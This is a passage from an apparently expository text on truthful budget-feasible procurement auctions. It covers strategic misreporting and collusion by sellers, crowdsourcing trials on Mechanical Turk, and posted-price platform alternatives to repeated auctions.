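The approximation ratio is about 2.62. A group including Amanatidis and Klumper later lowered it to 2. No deterministic truthful auction for whole items can do better than 2.41, so being able to buy parts of items reduces the value the buyer loses by requiring truthfulness.

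### Sellers with several different items

If a buyer treats a seller with two different items as two sellers, that seller can gain by lying. In the market with a budget of 100, equal values and costs of 10, 20, 24, 30 and 40, the equal-split rule pays the three cheapest sellers 30 each. Suppose one person owns the items that cost 10 and 30. If she bids 40 for the more expensive item, which would lose even at its true cost, her payment for the other rises to 33.33.

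The test procedure works when each seller has one private number, because monotonicity and threshold payments are then enough to guarantee truthfulness. They are no longer enough when sellers report a cost for every combination of their items. A tester can still compare a seller's profit from honest and dishonest reports, but she has many more possible lies to check. Neogi and colleagues base their auctions for such sellers on VCG payments, which remain truthful.

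Their guarantees use the benchmark described earlier, which leaves out the seller who matters most. If no seller accounts for more than 10 percent of the value of the best purchase, the benchmark is at least 90 percent of opt. With a single seller, the benchmark is zero, so the auction isn't guaranteed to obtain any value.

A buyer who chooses one of these auctions should check whether it keeps to the budget in every outcome or only on average. For additive values and costs, one fast auction keeps to the budget in every outcome. For XOS values and arbitrary costs, the version that needs only demand queries keeps to it on average, and the version with a hard budget needs more powerful queries.

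### Values and budgets that someone can influence

The auction gives sellers an incentive to report their costs truthfully, but if the buyer also relies on them to report the value of their items, a seller can gain by exaggerating. In the four-seller example, seller 4's item is worth 10 to the buyer and costs her 11, and she loses. If she claims it is worth 20, she moves up to second place, wins and is paid 20, while seller 3 drops out. She makes a profit of 9, and the true value of what the buyer gets falls from 90 to 80.

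When a seller must supply such information, the buyer can make it binding. In *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Singer and Mittal, 2013), each worker states how many tasks she wants to do. She receives nothing if she finishes fewer than she was assigned, so she gains nothing by overstating. The model also assumes that the buyer can check the quality of the work before paying.

The sellers do not have to know the budget, but the buyer has to fix it before seeing any bids. In the four-seller example, a buyer who had seen the bids could lower the budget from 100 to 90 and pay the same three winners 90 in total instead of 99. But each seller's bid would then affect her own payment, and sellers who expected this would bid more. The buyer should commit in advance to the budget, the values, the tie-breaking order and the random draws, for example by giving them to a third party.

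### Collusion

Two friends who own the items that cost 10 and 30 can do what the single owner did and share the 3.33. A larger group can gain much more. If, in the same market, the seller with a cost of 10 bids honestly and the other four bid 100, she wins alone and receives 100. The group then has 90 to share, compared with a total profit of 36 if everyone is honest, and the buyer gets one item instead of three.

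If sellers collude, payments still total at most B, because that bound holds for every set of bids. Collusion reduces the value the buyer gets, though, and no test of the program can detect it. Fixed posted prices leave sellers no way to collude, because no seller's answer changes another seller's offer. Prices that adjust to earlier answers make some collusion possible again.

One person with several accounts is a group of this kind. Singer and Mittal treated each internet address as a separate worker but note that this does not guarantee separate people.

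### Trials with real workers

The published trials come mostly from crowdsourcing, where each task costs little. Singer and Mittal built a platform on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and asked workers to estimate areas in pie charts. Their auction handles workers as they arrive. It divides time into stages, sets each stage's price by applying a version of the equal-split rule to earlier bids, and hires workers who bid no more than that price. Its proven guarantee is weak, only 1/120 of the best possible number of tasks even in the better version.

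In the first experiment, 391 workers each placed one bid of at most 40 cents per task. The bids averaged 16.33 cents. Singer and Mittal then simulated the auction on these bids in random order, with budgets from $50 to $1,000. The auction completed nearly half as many tasks as a buyer who knew all the costs could have bought, and almost as many as the equal-split rule did with access to all the bids. The price typically settled to within one or two cents after 16 to 32 bids.

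These simulations treat the bids as true costs, which the experiment could not verify. In a second experiment, workers could bid up to 15 times and winners received their own bids. Workers whose bids always won raised them, and workers whose bids kept losing lowered them. Almost no one whose bids always failed stayed beyond the sixth round, although each bid earned 3 cents. The groups were small, with 10 to 16 workers left in each by the fourth round. The results support the assumption that workers bid strategically and so may not bid their true costs, but they don't show that threshold payments lead workers to bid honestly.

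Bidding did not seem to reduce the quality of the work. The average error was 2.57 percentage points, compared with 2.59 in a control group paid a fixed price.

Singla and Krause (2013), in *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms*, tested posted prices that the buyer adjusts after each answer. The buyer starts with a list of possible prices, each 20 percent above the last, and estimates how often workers accept each one. It offers the price that looks best under an optimistic estimate, given how quickly that price would use up the budget. To get realistic costs, Singla and Krause asked 1,200 Mechanical Turk workers what monthly payment they would want to show advertisements on their social network page. About 72 percent were willing to take part, and they asked for a median of $25.

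In simulations on these answers, the method obtained over 180 percent more value than an earlier posted-price auction. Singla and Krause had to adjust the earlier auction's parameters by hand because the recommended ones did not work in practice. On simulated costs, their method did about as well as a version that was given every worker's bid. But the advertising scheme was hypothetical, and they did not run the auction live.

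*Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing Markets with Heterogeneous Tasks* considers workers who each choose which tasks they are willing to do, and tests its auctions in simulations and on a Wikipedia translation project with Mechanical Turk workers.

None of these trials covers the cases where the theory predicts the largest losses, such as one very valuable seller who costs most of the budget.

### When repeated auctions do not suit the market

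Anagnostides and colleagues argue that auctions are a poor fit for platforms that depend on steady contributions, such as videos or data. Contributors decide for themselves whether to take part, so the platform can't pick a set of winners and order the work from them. Running a new auction each time one of millions of AI agents uses a piece of content would be impractical. They also warn that contributors may see highly individualized payments as unfair.

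Their alternative is the platform described earlier, which collects no bids and pays each member B/v(S) times the value that the set S of members would lose without her. A newcomer with cost c_i gains by joining exactly when

v(S with i)·(1 − c_i/B) > v(S).

The product of v(S) and the factors (1 − c_i/B) for each member i of S rises every time a seller joins or leaves S because she gains by it. There are only finitely many possible sets, so these changes must eventually stop at a stable outcome.

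This can take exponentially many steps when contributions overlap, and Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable outcome is computationally hard in general. They therefore also analyze contributors who adjust by trial and error, using learning methods that ensure they do not regret their choices on average. If no cost exceeds a fraction λ < 1/2 of the budget, the best affordable value is at most 2/(1 − 2λ) times the average value under this learning. At λ = 0.1 the bound is 2.5, compared with 2.11 for stable outcomes.

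An auction still has advantages when the buyer purchases only once or the sellers are few and expensive. Contributors to a platform bear their costs before they know who else will join. If all four sellers in the running example join, seller 4 makes a loss and reduces seller 1's payment by 4.44. In an auction, both sellers know their payments before they start work.

Anagnostides and colleagues show that when an extra contributor can lower the total value and some costs are zero, no payment rule of this kind guarantees any fixed fraction of the best value, because harmful contributors may also join. The auctions for such values described in earlier sections avoid this problem because they select whom to hire and can refuse harmful contributors.
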